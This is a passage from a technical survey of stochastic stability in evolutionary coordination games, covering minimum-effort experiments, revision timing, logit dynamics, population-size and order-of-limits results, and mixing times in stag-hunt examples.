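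The trials with free effort are also evidence against copying as an explanation of the subjects' behavior. When effort costs nothing, everyone in a group earns the same, so a player who copies the higher earner has no reason to change. Yet almost everyone moved to 7, evidently because they understood that it can never earn less than a lower effort and may earn more.

### Replications and exceptions

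Later experiments filled in the sizes between 2 and 14. Weber, in *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups*, collects the results of several, all with seven effort levels, as they stood in the fifth period:

| Group size | Number of groups | Lowest effort was 7 | Lowest effort was 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37 | 86% | 5% |
| 3 | 27 | 18% | 37% |
| 6 | 10 | 0% | 80% |
| 8 or 9 | 7 | 0% | 100% |
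| 14 to 16 | 7 | 0% | 100% |

If each laboratory group is its own population, one mistake is enough to end high effort at any group size, while restoring it takes as many mistakes as there are members. The model therefore predicts low effort at every size, even in pairs and threes, where many groups did better. A simpler explanation for the difference between sizes is the members' initial choices. If each person chooses 7 with probability 0.31, as in the first period of the large groups, two people both do so about one time in ten, and fifteen people all do so about once in 40 million.

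Larger groups do not always fail to reach the efficient equilibrium. In *Maximum effort in the minimum-effort game* (Engelmann and Normann, 2010), groups of six playing the standard experiment in Copenhagen reached it frequently. The lowest effort was higher in groups with a larger share of Danes. Nationality changes neither the payoffs nor the group size, so counting mistakes cannot explain this difference, but the expectations people bring to the laboratory can.

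Weber showed that expectations can also be built up. Five groups that started with 12 members all ended with a lowest effort of 1. Other groups started with two members and grew to 12 on a schedule known to everyone. Several of these kept a lowest effort above 1, some of them at 7, when newcomers had seen the group's earlier results, but every group fell to 1 when newcomers had not. The groups had the same final size and payoffs but different histories, and stochastic stability does not depend on history.

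### Why short experiments test the model loosely

Robles (1997), in *Evolution and Long Run Equilibria in Coordination Games*, applies stochastic stability to the large-group design by adapting the dynamics of Mailath and colleagues to games that a whole population plays at once. Crawford proves a version for the laboratory games. If payoffs depend on the lowest effort, or any other effort ranked below the median, the least efficient equilibrium has all the long-run probability. If they depend on an effort ranked above the median, the most efficient equilibrium has all of it. If they depend on the median itself, every equilibrium has some.

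This agrees with the large groups, which fell to the lowest effort. It also seems to agree with further experiments by van Huyck and colleagues, in which payoffs depended on the median effort in groups of nine and different groups settled at different efforts. But each group stayed at its first-period median, while a population with continuing mistakes would move among the equilibria.

Crawford argues that such comparisons can never refute a prediction about the long run, because their data are finite. Suppose 16 people change partners every period and copy the higher earner, and 5 per cent of their choices are mistakes. If everyone starts at low effort, then by a rough calculation two people who both switch to high effort by mistake will be matched with each other about once in 50 periods. Over a ten-period session, about four populations in five would not yet have moved away from low effort,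 although high effort is the only stochastically stable outcome.

The subjects also lacked the information that the model's players use. After each period with changing partners, they learned only the lowest effort in their own pair. They couldn't see how people at other effort levels had fared, so if two partners both happened to choose 7, the others wouldn't know to copy them.

The subjects' mistakes also did not continue at a constant rate. In the large groups, the lowest effort fell in 9 of the 13 instances in which it could still fall. Crawford attributes this to differences in how subjects responded to the same announced minimum. The average subject moved only part of the way toward it, so without those differences the minimum would never have fallen. The differences play a role similar to that of mutations, but Crawford estimates that they decline steadily to zero as subjects learn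 to predict one another. The group then stays in one equilibrium because the variation that would move it to another has disappeared.

Some deviations were probably not mistakes. Feri, Gantner and colleagues (2022), in *Leading to Efficient Coordination*, asked players in a repeated version of the game what lowest effort they expected from the others. Many consistently chose efforts above their own forecast. A player who maximized the current period's payoff would match the forecast, and a player who copied the top earner would choose the lowest effort in the group, because the players who choose it always earn the most.

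A closer test of the population-size theorems would keep the group size fixed, announce the average earnings of both strategies after every period, and vary only n. The game with payoffs 3, 0, 2.9 and 2.5 would suit this test because a single deviator can destabilize all-A in a population of 20 but not in one of 70. The experimenter could start everyone at A and introduce one deviator instead of waiting for a mistake.

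## Revising one at a time or all at once

Under random matching, a few mutants who happen to meet can convert everyone else in a single period, but only if everyone can revise before the next matching. If players revise one at a time, a lucky matching converts only one of them, and the next reviser judges the strategies by a new matching. In a large population, this difference can determine which strategy prevails.

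### Three revision rules

The three rules differ only in who revises. Matching, selection and mutation work as before, and after a tie a reviser keeps the current strategy except by mistake.

Under simultaneous revision, all n players revise each period. Each player ends the period with A with probability 1 − ε if A is ahead, and with probability ε if B is ahead.

Under sequential revision, one randomly chosen player revises per period. Let r(z) be the probability that the matching puts A ahead when z players play A, and l(z) the probability that it puts B ahead. Then z rises by one with probability

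[(n − z)/n] · [ε + (1 − 2ε) r(z)]

and falls by one with probability

(z/n) · [ε + (1 − 2ε) l(z)].

The fraction in front is the probability that the reviser is someone whose switch would move z in that direction.

Under independent revision, each player revises with probability τ in each period, independently of the others. When τ = 1, revision is simultaneous. As τ shrinks, most periods pass without any revision and two players hardly ever revise in the same period, so the process approaches a slowed-down version of sequential revision. Miękisz points out that sequential revision captures the essentials of continuous time, in which each player waits a random time before reconsidering and no two reconsider at the same instant. Simultaneous revision suits populations that replace a whole generation at once, such as annual plants.

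### One lucky matching or twenty

The 30 hunters from the earlier example have payoffs 3, 0, 2 and 2, so stag (A) is efficient and hare (B) is risk-dominant. Stag earns a higher average payoff than hare exactly when pairs of two stag hunters outnumber mixed pairs.

When everyone revises, two stag hunters who meet convert the other 28 at once. When one player revises at a time, they convert only that player. The resulting three stag hunters can at best tie with the hare hunters, so it takes another mistake to reach four. From four on, lucky matchings can convert the rest without further mistakes, but the luck has to recur at every step. Stag is ahead with probability 0.4 per cent when there are 4 stag hunters, less than 0.1 per cent with 6, 1 per cent with 10, and only 25 per cent with 19. If we draw one matching at each size from 2 to 22, leaving out 3, the chance that stag is ahead in all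 twenty is about 2 × 10⁻³⁰.

This luck requires no mistakes, so the result for vanishing ε hardly changes. Under sequential revision, it takes three mistakes to establish the stag hunt and eight to end it, and all-stag is still the only stochastically stable state. At a realistic mistake rate, though, the outcome is the opposite. We can compute the stationary distribution μ exactly, because a population that moves only between neighboring states must cross from z to z + 1 as often as it crosses back. So μ(z + 1)/μ(z) equals the probability of rising from z divided by the probability of falling from z + 1, and multiplying these ratios gives the whole distribution.

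| Revision by 30 hunters | Mistakes from all-hare to all-stag | Mistakes from all-stag to all-hare | Time with a majority hunting stag, at ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous | 2 | 8 | All but one ten-millionth |
| Sequential | 3 | 8 | About 2 × 10⁻¹³ |

When hunters revise one at a time, the population has at most two stag hunters 98 per cent of the time. It would spend more time at all-stag than at all-hare only if hunters made mistakes less often than about three times in a million.

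### Large populations that revise together

Miękisz examines what happens when ε stays fixed and the population size n grows. Miękisz's theorem for simultaneous revision has two parts, both of which are too strong. The first is that the share of time at all-A tends to one as ε goes to zero, for every n. The second is that this share tends to one as n goes to infinity, for every ε below 1.

The first part contradicts Miękisz's own theorem that the risk-dominant strategy is stochastically stable in small populations. For instance, with payoffs 3, 0, 2.9 and 2.5, all-A is the only stochastically stable state exactly when the population has at least 62 players.

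The second part fails at ε = 1/2. About half of the hunters end each period hunting stag, whichever strategy was ahead. Stag hunters average about 1.5 in the next matching and hare hunters earn 2, so hare is ahead in almost every period.

The gap in the proof is a lower bound on the probability of moving from all-B to all-A. Miękisz claims that this probability exceeds ε²/(n − 1), the probability that two particular players both slip and then meet. The bound leaves out everyone else's slips. In a population of 3,000 with ε = 0.01, about 30 hunters slip in each period. If two of them meet, the other 28 or so probably meet hare hunters, and the stag hunters' average stays low. The bound is 3 × 10⁻⁸, but the actual probability is below 10⁻¹¹.

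The conclusion still holds for small ε, as we can see by comparing how fast the two transition probabilities shrink. One way to reach all-stag is for both members of one pair to slip while nobody else does. The probability of moving up is therefore at least

(n/2) ε² (1 − ε)^(n−2),

which at ε = 0.01 shrinks roughly like e^(−0.01n). Moving down requires more than a quarter of the population to slip in the same period, and the probability of that is at most e^(−0.59n). With 1,000 hunters, the way up has a probability of at least two in a million per period, and the way down has a probability below 10⁻²⁵⁸. Large populations therefore spend nearly all their time at all-stag. The same comparison works for any pairwise coordination game with an efficient A. The share of players who must slip to end all-A stays fixed, so the way down becomes ever less likely as ε shrinks, while the factor (1 −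 ε)^(n−2) in the way up approaches one.

For this stag hunt we can find where the theorem stops being true. Since slips are independent, a pair in a population that was at all-hare consists of two stag hunters with probability ε² and is mixed with probability 2ε(1 − ε), independently of the other pairs. Standard estimates for sums of independent variables show that the probability of moving up shrinks like R^(n/2) and the probability of moving down like S^(n/2), where

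R = (1 − ε)² + 2√(2ε³(1 − ε)) and S = ε² + 2√(2ε(1 − ε)³).

The difference R − S equals (1 − 2ε)(1 − 2√(2ε(1 − ε))), which is positive when the mistake rate ε is below (2 − √2)/4, or about 14.6 per cent. A large population that revises simultaneously hunts stag below that rate and hare just above it.

### Large populations that revise one at a time

When players revise one at a time, Miękisz finds the opposite, because the luck of the matching averages out in a large population. If 10 hunters out of 30 hunt stag, stag is ahead in one matching out of a hundred, but if 100 out of 300 do, it is ahead in only one out of four billion. As n grows, B is almost surely ahead when the share of A-players is below x*, the share at the mixed equilibrium, and A is almost surely ahead when it is above.

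To see what this does to the long run, consider configurations, which record not only how many players play A but which ones. Turning one more player into an A-player multiplies a configuration's long-run weight by about ε/(1 − ε) while the share of A is below x*, and by the inverse of this when it is above. The road from all-B to all-A has x*n steps of the unfavorable kind and (1 − x*)n of the favorable kind. The weight of all-A relative to all-B is therefore roughly

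[ε/(1 − ε)]^((2x* − 1)n).

Since B is risk-dominant, x* exceeds one half, and this ratio goes to zero as n grows. A large population that earns its payoffs from single random matches therefore behaves like one in which everyone meets everyone. For 30 hunters, the formula gives 10⁻²⁰ and the exact calculation gives 2 × 10⁻¹³, so luck in matching still has a small effect at that size.

Miękisz proved that for any share β, however small, and any probability close to one, there is a low mutation rate ε at which every large enough population has at most βn A-players with that probability. The mutation rate has to be lower for smaller β, because mistakes alone keep a share of about ε playing A.

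The result extends to independent revision if τ < ε/n³. For 30 hunters and ε = 0.01, this bound is just under four in ten million. At the bound, some hunter revises about once in 90,000 periods, and when one does, the chance that another revises in the same period is about one in 190,000. The bound depends on ε because a joint revision can take the place of a mistake, so joint revisions have to be rarer than mistakes. The factor n³ comes from a generous count of trees in the proof, so the result may well hold for larger τ.

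Some bound is necessary, however. Suppose that τ = 1/2 and ε = 0.01, and that a large population near all-hare has exactly two stag hunters, who meet. About half of the others switch to stag. Hare usually does better in such a mixed population, but stag does better again with a probability that shrinks like e^(−0.028n). Half of the remaining hare hunters then switch, and with three quarters of the population hunting stag, which is above x* = 2/3, stag is almost certain to take over. The probability of the whole route is about e^(−0.04n), still vastly more than the e^(−0.59n) for the way back to all-hare. At τ = 0.1 the population needs eleven lucky matchings in a row, and the probability falls to about e^(−0.4n), but the efficient strategy still wins. The outcome therefore depends on how many players revise in response to the same matching. With 1 per cent mistakes, a large population hunts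 stag if a tenth of its players do so, and hare if they revise one at a time.

### Mixtures that last when players revise one by one

In groups of three, timing affects not only which uniform state prevails but also whether the population becomes uniform at all. Here is a game that satisfies the conditions of a theorem by Kamiński and colleagues:

| Co-players who choose A | Two | One | None |
|---|---|---|---|
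| A earns | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| B earns | 2 | 6 | 4 |

All-A is evolutionarily stable and all-B is not. If everyone meets everyone, there is also a stable mixture with 9 per cent A-players, which attracts every population that starts with some A-players but fewer than 91 per cent.

If ε goes to zero while τ stays fixed, all-A is the only stochastically stable state, because it takes one mistake to reach and two to leave.

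When 60 players revise one at a time, the number of A-players cannot fall from one to zero without a mistake, because a lone A-player is ahead in every matching. Starting from 12 or fewer, it also cannot rise above 12 without a mistake. B is ahead in every matching when there are 13 to 47 A-players, and A can at best tie when there are 12 or 48. The states with 1 to 12 A-players therefore form a recurrent set, meaning that without mistakes the population never leaves the set and keeps returning to each state in it. Moving from this set to all-A takes 37 mistakes, which raise the number of A-players from 12 to 49. Leaving all-A takes two mistakes, after which chance alone can bring the population down to the recurrent set.

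The theorem of Kamiński and colleagues covers games with a > 0 > c in which

a1 < c2, b1 < a2 and b2 > c1.

These conditions ensure that B does better than A in every matching when between one third and two thirds of the population play A. If n is large, ε is small, and τ is smaller than a bound that depends on both, at least two thirds of the population play B almost all the time, although A is the only evolutionarily stable pure strategy. In the game above, a large population stays close to the mixture, with about 91 per cent playing B.

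By the balance of flows, a population of 60 players who revise one at a time spends less than one part in 50,000 of its time at all-B. The theorem allows this state, and one mistake is enough to reach it from a state with a single A-player, but the population rarely has just one A-player.

The order in which τ and ε become small matters because the recurrent set is closed only if players revise strictly one at a time. For any positive τ, many players may revise in the same period. If 11 A-players are all in different triples, they do better than the B-players, and if 38 of the 49 B-players then revise together, the population passes 48 A-players and can go on to all-A without a mistake. At τ = 0.1, the probability that so many revise at once is below 10⁻²⁸ per period. If ε goes to zero while τ stays fixed, mistakes become rarer than this, so the population eventually reaches all-A this way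 and stays there until two mistakes happen in the same period. If τ goes to zero first, so many players revising at once becomes rarer than any number of mistakes, and the mixture persists.

Timing also matters in games where a and c are both negative. In these games, one mistake is enough to move the population out of either uniform state, and a population that revises all at once spends half its time at each. Swapping the payoffs 3 and 2 in the table above gives such a game, and its stable mixture still has 9 per cent A-players.

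With small τ, the two shares are far from equal. A second theorem of Kamiński and colleagues takes τ small and then lets ε go to zero, and it finds that the population spends nearly all its time at all-B if

a1 < c2, b1 < c2 and b2 > a1.

In the example with 60 players, B can spread from a single player in an otherwise all-A population, one player at a time, because B is ahead in every matching while more than 12 A-players remain. The population reaches all-B as soon as the last two A-players share a triple and revise in the same period. A can be ahead only when there are at most 11 A-players, so at least 49 B-players must all revise at once to complete the switch to all-A. At τ = 0.1, 49 players all revise in the same period with probability 10⁻⁴⁹. The two uniform states are equally easy to upset, but the population almost always returns to all-B after a mistake there.

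### Timing when mistakes depend on their cost

Timing matters much less in the average-payoff model. When 30 hunters all meet one another, it takes 21 mistakes to establish the stag hunt and 10 to end it, whether they revise all at once or one at a time.

Whether players revise one at a time or all at once can matter again when they choose best replies but make mistakes less often when they would lose more payoff. In the logit rule, which Blume introduced into the subject in 1993, a player who revises against the others' current choices picks a strategy that earns u with probability proportional to e^(βu), where a larger β means less noise. A mistake that earns w less than the best reply then has a probability of order e^(−βw). As β grows, the most likely route from one equilibrium to another is therefore the one with the smallest total loss, rather than the fewest mistakes.

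When players revise one at a time, the rule has a simple long-run distribution in exact potential games. In such a game, whenever one player switches, a single function P of everyone's choices changes by the same amount as that player's payoff. The long-run weight of a state is proportional to e^(βP), so only the states with the highest P are stochastically stable. In a pairwise coordination game, the state with the highest P is the risk-dominant equilibrium.

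Alós-Ferrer and Netzer (2010), in *The logit-response dynamics*, characterized the stochastically stable states for any rule about which players may revise their strategies. They later called the selection of potential maximizers a knife-edge result, because it can fail even in exact potential games when several players may revise together.

A small game shows how. Three players each choose A or B, and all of them receive the same payoff, which is then also the potential:

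| Who plays B | Nobody | Only 1, or only 2 | Only 3 | 1 and 2 | 3 and one other | Everybody |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each player earns | 10 | 9 | 4 | 0 | 5 | 9 |

All-A and all-B are both equilibria, and all-A has the higher potential. If the players revise one at a time, the smallest total loss on a path from all-A to all-B is 5. Player 1 switches first at a loss of 1, player 3 then switches at a loss of 4, and player 2 gains by following. The smallest total loss on a path back is 4, for example when player 1 switches to A and the others gain by following. All-A is therefore stochastically stable.

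If any subset of the players may revise in the same period, players 1 and 2 can leave all-A together, each expecting the others to stay and so to lose only 1. Everyone then gets a payoff of 0, and player 3 does best by switching to B, which completes the move to all-B. The expected losses along this route total 2 instead of 5, while those on the way back still total 4, so all-B is stochastically stable. Joint revision makes everyone worse off here, whereas it helped the efficient strategy in the randomly matched stag hunt. In both games, it matters because players act on information that their own simultaneous changes make out of date.

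Joint revision can even lead to states that are not equilibria. Alós-Ferrer and Netzer (2017), in *On the convergence of logit-response to (strict) Nash equilibria*, discuss a two-player game in which both players earn 0 if both choose B and 1 otherwise, so (B, B) is not an equilibrium. At (A, A), neither player loses anything by switching alone. When β is large, players who revise one at a time almost never reach (B, B). If both revise in every period, each chooses A or B with equal probability at (A, A), and they are at (B, B) about a ninth of the time. *The logit-response dynamics* claimed that play converges to Nash equilibria in a class that includes this game, and the 2017 paper supplies the missing condition.

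That paper also studies weakly acyclic games, in which a sequence of best replies by one player at a time can lead from any state to a strict equilibrium, where every player would lose by deviating alone. It proves that only strict equilibria are stochastically stable in these games under the logit rule, provided that each player sometimes revises alone. Sequential revision and independent revision with τ below 1 satisfy this condition, but simultaneous revision does not. Under simultaneous revision, two players who want to match but start at A and B will swap strategies every period if both always choose a best reply.

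*Characterizing Oscillations in Heterogeneous Populations of Coordinators and Anticoordinators* (2022) studies these differences in larger populations, where some people want to do what most others do and some want to do the opposite. The equilibria are the same whether people revise together or in turn, because nobody wants to change at an equilibrium. But a cycle that is stable when everyone revises together can correspond to an unstable set of states when people revise in turn.

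When one player revises at a time, unequal revision rates don't change the long-run distribution of an exact potential game, because revising more often speeds up a player's moves in both directions equally. In other games, unequal rates can change the distribution. *Priority Coordination Games* (2026) computes an example with five players and a high level of noise, in which the effect of unequal rates on the distribution is of the same order as the effect of the payoffs.

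Engineers who use the logit rule to coordinate groups of machines can avoid the problem because they choose the rule themselves. Strict turn-taking is often impractical for these machines. *Revisiting log-linear learning* (Marden and Shamma, 2012) proposes variants of the rule that let several machines revise at once and still make the potential maximizers stochastically stable.

Some results for two-strategy coordination games also hold for every revision rule. Alós-Ferrer and Netzer (2015), in *Robust stochastic stability*, show that the logit rule selects potential maximizers regardless of revision timing in symmetric two-strategy games that are supermodular. A game is supermodular if each additional player who chooses A makes A more attractive relative to B. When all mistakes are equally likely, regardless of how much payoff they lose, a weaker form of this condition is enough to make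 selection independent of timing.

A recent model suggests that the same can hold when players are not all alike. *Heterogeneous Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning in Coordination Games* (2026) models a population of two groups with different attitudes to risk, in which one randomly chosen player revises at each step. Suppose the groups are equally large, and one prefers A once 20 per cent of the population play it, the other only once 80 per cent do. The population can then split, with one group playing A and the other B. Moving from either uniform state to the split requires mistakes by 20 per cent of the population, and moving from the split to either uniform state requires mistakes by 30 per cent. The split is therefore the only stochastically stable equilibrium, although everyone would be better off if all played A. These counts stay the same if everyone revises at once, because each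 player responds only to the overall share of A-players, not to the outcomes of random matches.

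## How small the mutation rate must be, and the order of limits

Stochastic stability describes a population in the limit as the mistake rate goes to zero, but real mistake rates are small and positive. Whether the limit is a good guide to behavior at those rates depends on the population size n, the number of rounds R and the revision probability τ. Each of these can also be taken to a limit, and the outcome can depend on the order in which the limits are taken.

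The probability that none of n players mutates in a given period is (1 − ε)^n, where ε is the mutation rate. This probability goes to 1 if ε goes to 0 while n stays fixed, but it goes to 0 if n goes to infinity while ε stays fixed, so the two limits do not commute.

### What each limit describes

Sandholm (2010) explains in *Orders of limits for stationary distributions, stochastic dominance, and stochastic stability* that when one quantity goes to its limit before another, the first governs which equilibrium the population selects, because the other is still fixed at that point. The table applies this to a pairwise coordination game with an efficient strategy A and a risk-dominant strategy B, in which randomly matched players copy the strategy that has just earned more. In every row, ε eventually goes to zero.

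| What goes to its limit first | What this describes | Where the population spends its time |
|---|---|---|
| ε → 0 | Mistakes are rarer than any lucky matching | All-A, if n is large enough |
| R → ∞ | Luck averages out over rounds | All-B |
| n → ∞, one player revises at a time | Luck averages out over players | Nearly everyone plays B |
| n → ∞, everyone revises at once | One lucky matching converts everybody | Nearly everyone plays A |
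| τ → 0 | Two players never revise together | All-A, if n is large enough |

Miękisz describes many rounds and many players as alternative ways to represent weak matching noise. But a large population can replace many rounds only if few players revise at once. *Large Population Limits for Evolutionary Dynamics with Random Matching* (2012) describes a similar problem for a class of games in the model of Mailath and colleagues. As the population grows, the stationary distribution under random matching does not approach the one that expected payoffs would produce.

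When players are matched in pairs, letting τ go to zero first changes only the number of mistakes needed for a transition. With triples, it can change the outcome. In the earlier game, for example, the stable mixture persists if τ goes to zero first but disappears if ε goes to zero first.

### Three regimes as the population grows

Miękisz, in *Equilibrium transitions in finite populations of players*, combines the results for small populations, vanishing mistakes and large populations into one theorem. It concerns the same kind of game, with random matching and independent revision. Choose a tolerance δ and a share β, both as small as you like. If ε is small enough, there are four population sizes n1 < n2 < n3 < n4 with these properties:

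- If n < n1, the population spends more than 1 − δ of its time at all-B.
- If n2 < n < n3, it spends more than 1 − δ of its time at all-A.
- If n > n4 and τ < ε/n³, then for more than 1 − δ of the time at most βn players choose A.

The size n1 is the bound (2a − b − c)/(a − c) from the theorem on small populations, and neither n1 nor n2 depends on ε. As ε goes to zero, n3 and n4 go to infinity, and so do the gaps between n2 and n3 and between n3 and n4. The theorem does not cover sizes between n3 and n4. It implies that any population larger than n4 will switch from B to A once ε is small enough, because its size then falls between n2 and the new, larger n3.

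The stag hunt with payoffs 3, 0, 2 and 2 goes through all three regimes as the population grows. Suppose that one hunter revises at a time and that one choice in a million is a mistake. Six hunters spend nearly all their time hunting hare, because it takes three mistakes to establish the stag hunt and only two to end it. Thirty hunters spend more than 99 per cent of their time hunting stag. Sixty hunters mostly hunt hare again, and all-stag has less than one ten-millionth of the weight of all-hare. With one mistake in a hundred choices, there is no middle regime, and populations of every size mostly hunt hare.

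### Why large populations need a set of states

The third part of the theorem concerns all states with at most βn players choosing A, while the other two parts concern a single state. The third part needs a set of states because, in a large population, somebody is almost always making a mistake. Suppose 1,000 hunters near all-hare revise one at a time, with ε = 0.01. On average, ten of them hunt stag by mistake. The state in which nobody hunts stag has a long-run weight of about 0.00004, while the states with at most 20 stag hunters have a combined weight of more than 0.99.

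Miękisz therefore uses a second notion, ensemble stability. A configuration, which records every player's strategy, is ensemble stable with tolerance δ if, in every large enough population, each player departs from it with probability below δ. It is low-noise ensemble stable if every tolerance δ > 0 can be met by making the noise low enough.

A configuration can be stable in one sense but not the other. In Miękisz's example, players on a square grid play with their four neighbors and revise by the logit rule. There are two equilibrium strategies, X and Y, and a third strategy, Z, that gives the lowest payoff whatever the neighbors do. Everyone gets the same payoff when all play X as when all play Y, so as the noise vanishes, a population of fixed size spends half its time in each of these states. But in a large population with low, fixed noise, nearly everyone plays Y.

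The cause is the useless strategy Z. At all-Y, a player can switch to either X or Z, and each switch lowers the total payoff by 8. At all-X, a switch to Y also lowers the total by 8, but a switch to Z lowers it by 15.2. All-Y therefore has twice as many switches that lower the total by only 8. For a rough count, suppose that each of these switches multiplies the weight of a configuration by 0.001 and that switches are independent. With n players, the configurations around all-Y then weigh 1.002^n in total, and those around all-X weigh 1.001^n. The ratio is 1.1 with 100 players and about 22,000 with 10,000 players.

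When X has a slightly higher payoff, only all-X is stochastically stable, but a large population still mostly plays Y over a range of low noise levels. It switches to X when the noise falls below that range. The zero-noise limit therefore predicts the wrong strategy throughout the range.

### How fast the threshold falls

Miękisz's theorem does not give the sizes n3 and n4, but a heuristic argument shows how they depend on ε. Take the stag hunt with one reviser at a time, and suppose that mistakes are so rare that each transition uses as few of them as possible. It takes three mistakes to establish the stag hunt and about n/4 to end it. Every other step against the average payoffs relies on a lucky matching. Let U be the product of the probabilities of the matchings needed on the way up to all-stag, and D the corresponding product on the way down. The weight of all-stag relative to all-hare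 is then about

ε³U / (ε^(n/4) D).

For 30 hunters, the exact number of mistakes on the way down is 8, U is 1.7 × 10⁻³⁰ and D is 0.004. The two weights are equal when ε⁵ = U/D, so ε is about 3 × 10⁻⁶, which agrees with the exact stationary distribution.

In a large population, we can estimate U from the share x of stag hunters. Below the mixed equilibrium x*, stag is ahead only if the matching produces unusually few mixed pairs. The probability of this shrinks like e^(−I(x)n), where I(x) is a positive number that measures how unusual the matching must be. On the way up there are about x*n such steps, each with an exponent proportional to n, so their product shrinks like e^(−κn²). Here κ is the area under I(x) between 0 and x*, which is about 0.029 in this game. The product D shrinks much more slowly, with a constant of about 0.001. Setting ε^(n/4) equal to U/D gives

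ε ≈ e^(−Cn), with C ≈ 0.11.

All-stag therefore prevails only if ε is below a threshold that falls exponentially with the population size. The constant C depends on the payoffs, but the same argument applies to any pairwise coordination game in which A is efficient and B is risk-dominant.

The estimate leaves out factors that shrink like powers of n, and these are large in populations of moderate size. Multiplying out the matching probabilities exactly gives the following thresholds:

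| Hunters | Mistakes from all-hare to all-stag | Mistakes from all-stag to all-hare | All-stag outweighs all-hare if ε is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3 | 2 | No such ε |
| 12 | 3 | 4 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 30 | 3 | 8 | 3.4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 60 | 3 | 16 | 2.8 × 10⁻⁷ |

The threshold first rises with n because ending the stag hunt takes more and more mistakes. It then falls because reaching the stag hunt takes more and more luck. For 60 hunters, the exponential alone would give a threshold of one in a thousand, which is several thousand times too high. For 1,000 hunters, the exponential gives about 10⁻⁴⁹, and the exact threshold is even lower. All populations of people or animals make mistakes more often than that. If the members of such a population revise their strategies one at a time, the stochastically stable state is irrelevant, and hare is the realistic outcome.

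When everyone revises at once, no similar threshold applies, and large populations of these hunters prefer stag as long as ε is below about 15 per cent.

### More rounds at a fixed mistake rate

The number of rounds R also trades off against the mistake rate ε. Ellison and colleagues distinguish two senses in which frequent matching might make luck negligible. In the first, the stationary distribution approaches that of the average-payoff model as R grows with ε fixed. In the second, ε first goes to zero for each R, and the resulting limits approach the average-payoff limit as R grows.

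For a fixed ε, the stationary distribution under random matching almost always converges to that of the average-payoff model as the number of rounds R grows. In their setting, the probability of moving from one state to another is a function of the average payoffs that the strategies earned over the R rounds. By the law of large numbers, these averages approach the expected payoffs. If the function is continuous at the expected payoffs, the transition probabilities converge, and so does the stationary distribution, provided that the average-payoff model has only one (their Theorem 1). A rule of copying the higher earner is discontinuous only where the two strategies earn the same. Expected payoffs are tied only for exceptional payoff matrices, so the result holds for generic games. If the average-payoff process also has no fixed cycles, the probabilities of the states at each date converge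 too, uniformly over all dates.

The result can fail when expected payoffs tie exactly. Ellison and colleagues give an example with three players, two of whom are drawn to play in each round. A lone A-player's expected earnings equal the average of the two B-players'. If R is finite but large, chance breaks the tie, and the lone A-player earns more about half the time. One mistake can then lead from all-B to all-A, while the return needs two. With infinitely many rounds the tie is exact, and their rule resolves it in favor of B, so each transition needs two mistakes. As ε goes to zero, the share of time the population spends at all-A tends to 1 with large finite R but to 1/2 with infinite R.

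There is no such tie among 30 hunters with payoffs 3, 0, 2 and 2, so the population must return to hunting hare once there are enough rounds per period. If everyone revises at once and ε = 0.01, the population hunts stag about 98 per cent of the time with 10 rounds per period, but hare about 96 per cent of the time with 14. If ε then falls to 0.001, the population with 14 rounds hunts stag more than 100,000 times as often as hare.

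Ellison and colleagues also find a condition under which the order does not matter. Let p(R, ε) be the probability of a particular transition with R rounds, and p(∞, ε) its probability with infinitely many. Their Theorem 3 requires that

p(R, ε) / p(∞, ε)

approach 1 for every transition when ε goes to zero first and R goes to infinity afterwards. It is not enough for the two probabilities to be close. They must also shrink at the same rate as mistakes become rare.

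The random-matching model fails this test in the state with two A-players, as they point out. Let g(R) be the probability that the two A-players come out ahead over R rounds. With infinitely many rounds they never do, so the population can reach all-A in one step only if all n players make a mistake, which has probability ε^n. With R rounds, the probability is

g(R)(1 − ε)^n + (1 − g(R))ε^n.

For 30 hunters and 14 rounds, g(R) is about 2 × 10⁻¹². The absolute difference between the two transition probabilities is therefore tiny, so the stationary distribution converges when ε is fixed. But their ratio is about 10⁴⁸ at ε = 0.01 and goes to infinity as ε goes to zero.

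Theorem 4 weakens the condition by imposing it only on transitions in the trees with the fewest mistakes. The random-matching model still fails this weaker condition, because the route to all-A with the fewest mistakes includes the step from two A-players to all-A. The earlier result (their Theorem 6) that the set of states certain to end at all-B can grow only when R becomes infinite reflects the same discontinuity. Rules that respond smoothly to payoff differences can satisfy the condition, because a small amount of luck then has only a small effect.

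### How long the population takes

The order of limits also matters for how long a population takes to reach its long-run behavior. Suppose that 30 hunters all revise in every period and that ε = 0.01. Starting from all-hare, random matching leads to all-stag in essentially one way, which is that both members of one pair slip and nobody else does. There are 15 pairs, so the probability per period is

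15 × 0.01² × 0.99²⁸ ≈ 0.0011,

and the average wait is about 900 periods.

In the average-payoff model, the easier move is from all-stag to all-hare, which needs at least ten mistakes in the same period. There are about 30 million ways to choose ten of the hunters, and each has probability 0.01¹⁰ × 0.99²⁰. The probability of exactly ten mistakes in a period is therefore about 2.5 × 10⁻¹³, so the average wait is about 4 × 10¹² periods.

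| How the hunters meet | Average wait at all-hare | Average wait at all-stag |
|---|---|---|
| One random match | About 900 periods | About 7 × 10⁹ periods |
| Everyone meets everyone | About 8 × 10³⁴ periods | About 4 × 10¹² periods |

If a period is a day, randomly matched hunters take two and a half years to reach the stag hunt, while hunters who all meet one another take 11 billion years, nearly the age of the universe, to leave it. Both models have a single stochastically stable state, but only the random-matching model reaches it from the other equilibrium in a practically relevant time.

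A process's mixing time is how long it takes for its starting point to stop mattering. *Mixing times in evolutionary game dynamics* (Black, Traulsen and Galla, 2012) studies it. When everyone revises at once, the population in effect jumps between two states. If the two jumps have probabilities p and q, the influence of the starting point is multiplied by 1 − p − q each period. The mixing time is therefore roughly 1/(p + q), which depends mainly on the more likely jump. It is about 900 periods under random matching and about 4 × 10¹² under average payoffs.

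Rarer mistakes lengthen these waits. At ε = 0.001, the randomly matched hunters wait about 70,000 periods for the stag hunt. The wait is much longer when they revise one at a time. At ε = 10⁻⁶, where all-stag has more than 99 per cent of the long-run weight, the average wait at all-hare exceeds 10³⁹ periods. In this case, a mutation rate small enough for the stochastically stable state to prevail in the long run also makes that state practically unreachable from all-hare.

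### When mutants arrive one at a time

Biologists often use a different approximation for rare mutations, assuming that each mutant either takes over the population or dies out before the next one appears. The population then jumps between uniform states. If a single A-mutant takes over a B population with probability φ_A, and a single B-mutant takes over an A population with probability φ_B, the long-run share of time at all-A is φ_A/(φ_A + φ_B). *Two timescales in stochastic evolutionary games* (2024) derives this approximation by taking 1/ε steps as the unit of time. As ε goes to zero, takeovers become instantaneous on this scale, and only the jumps remain.

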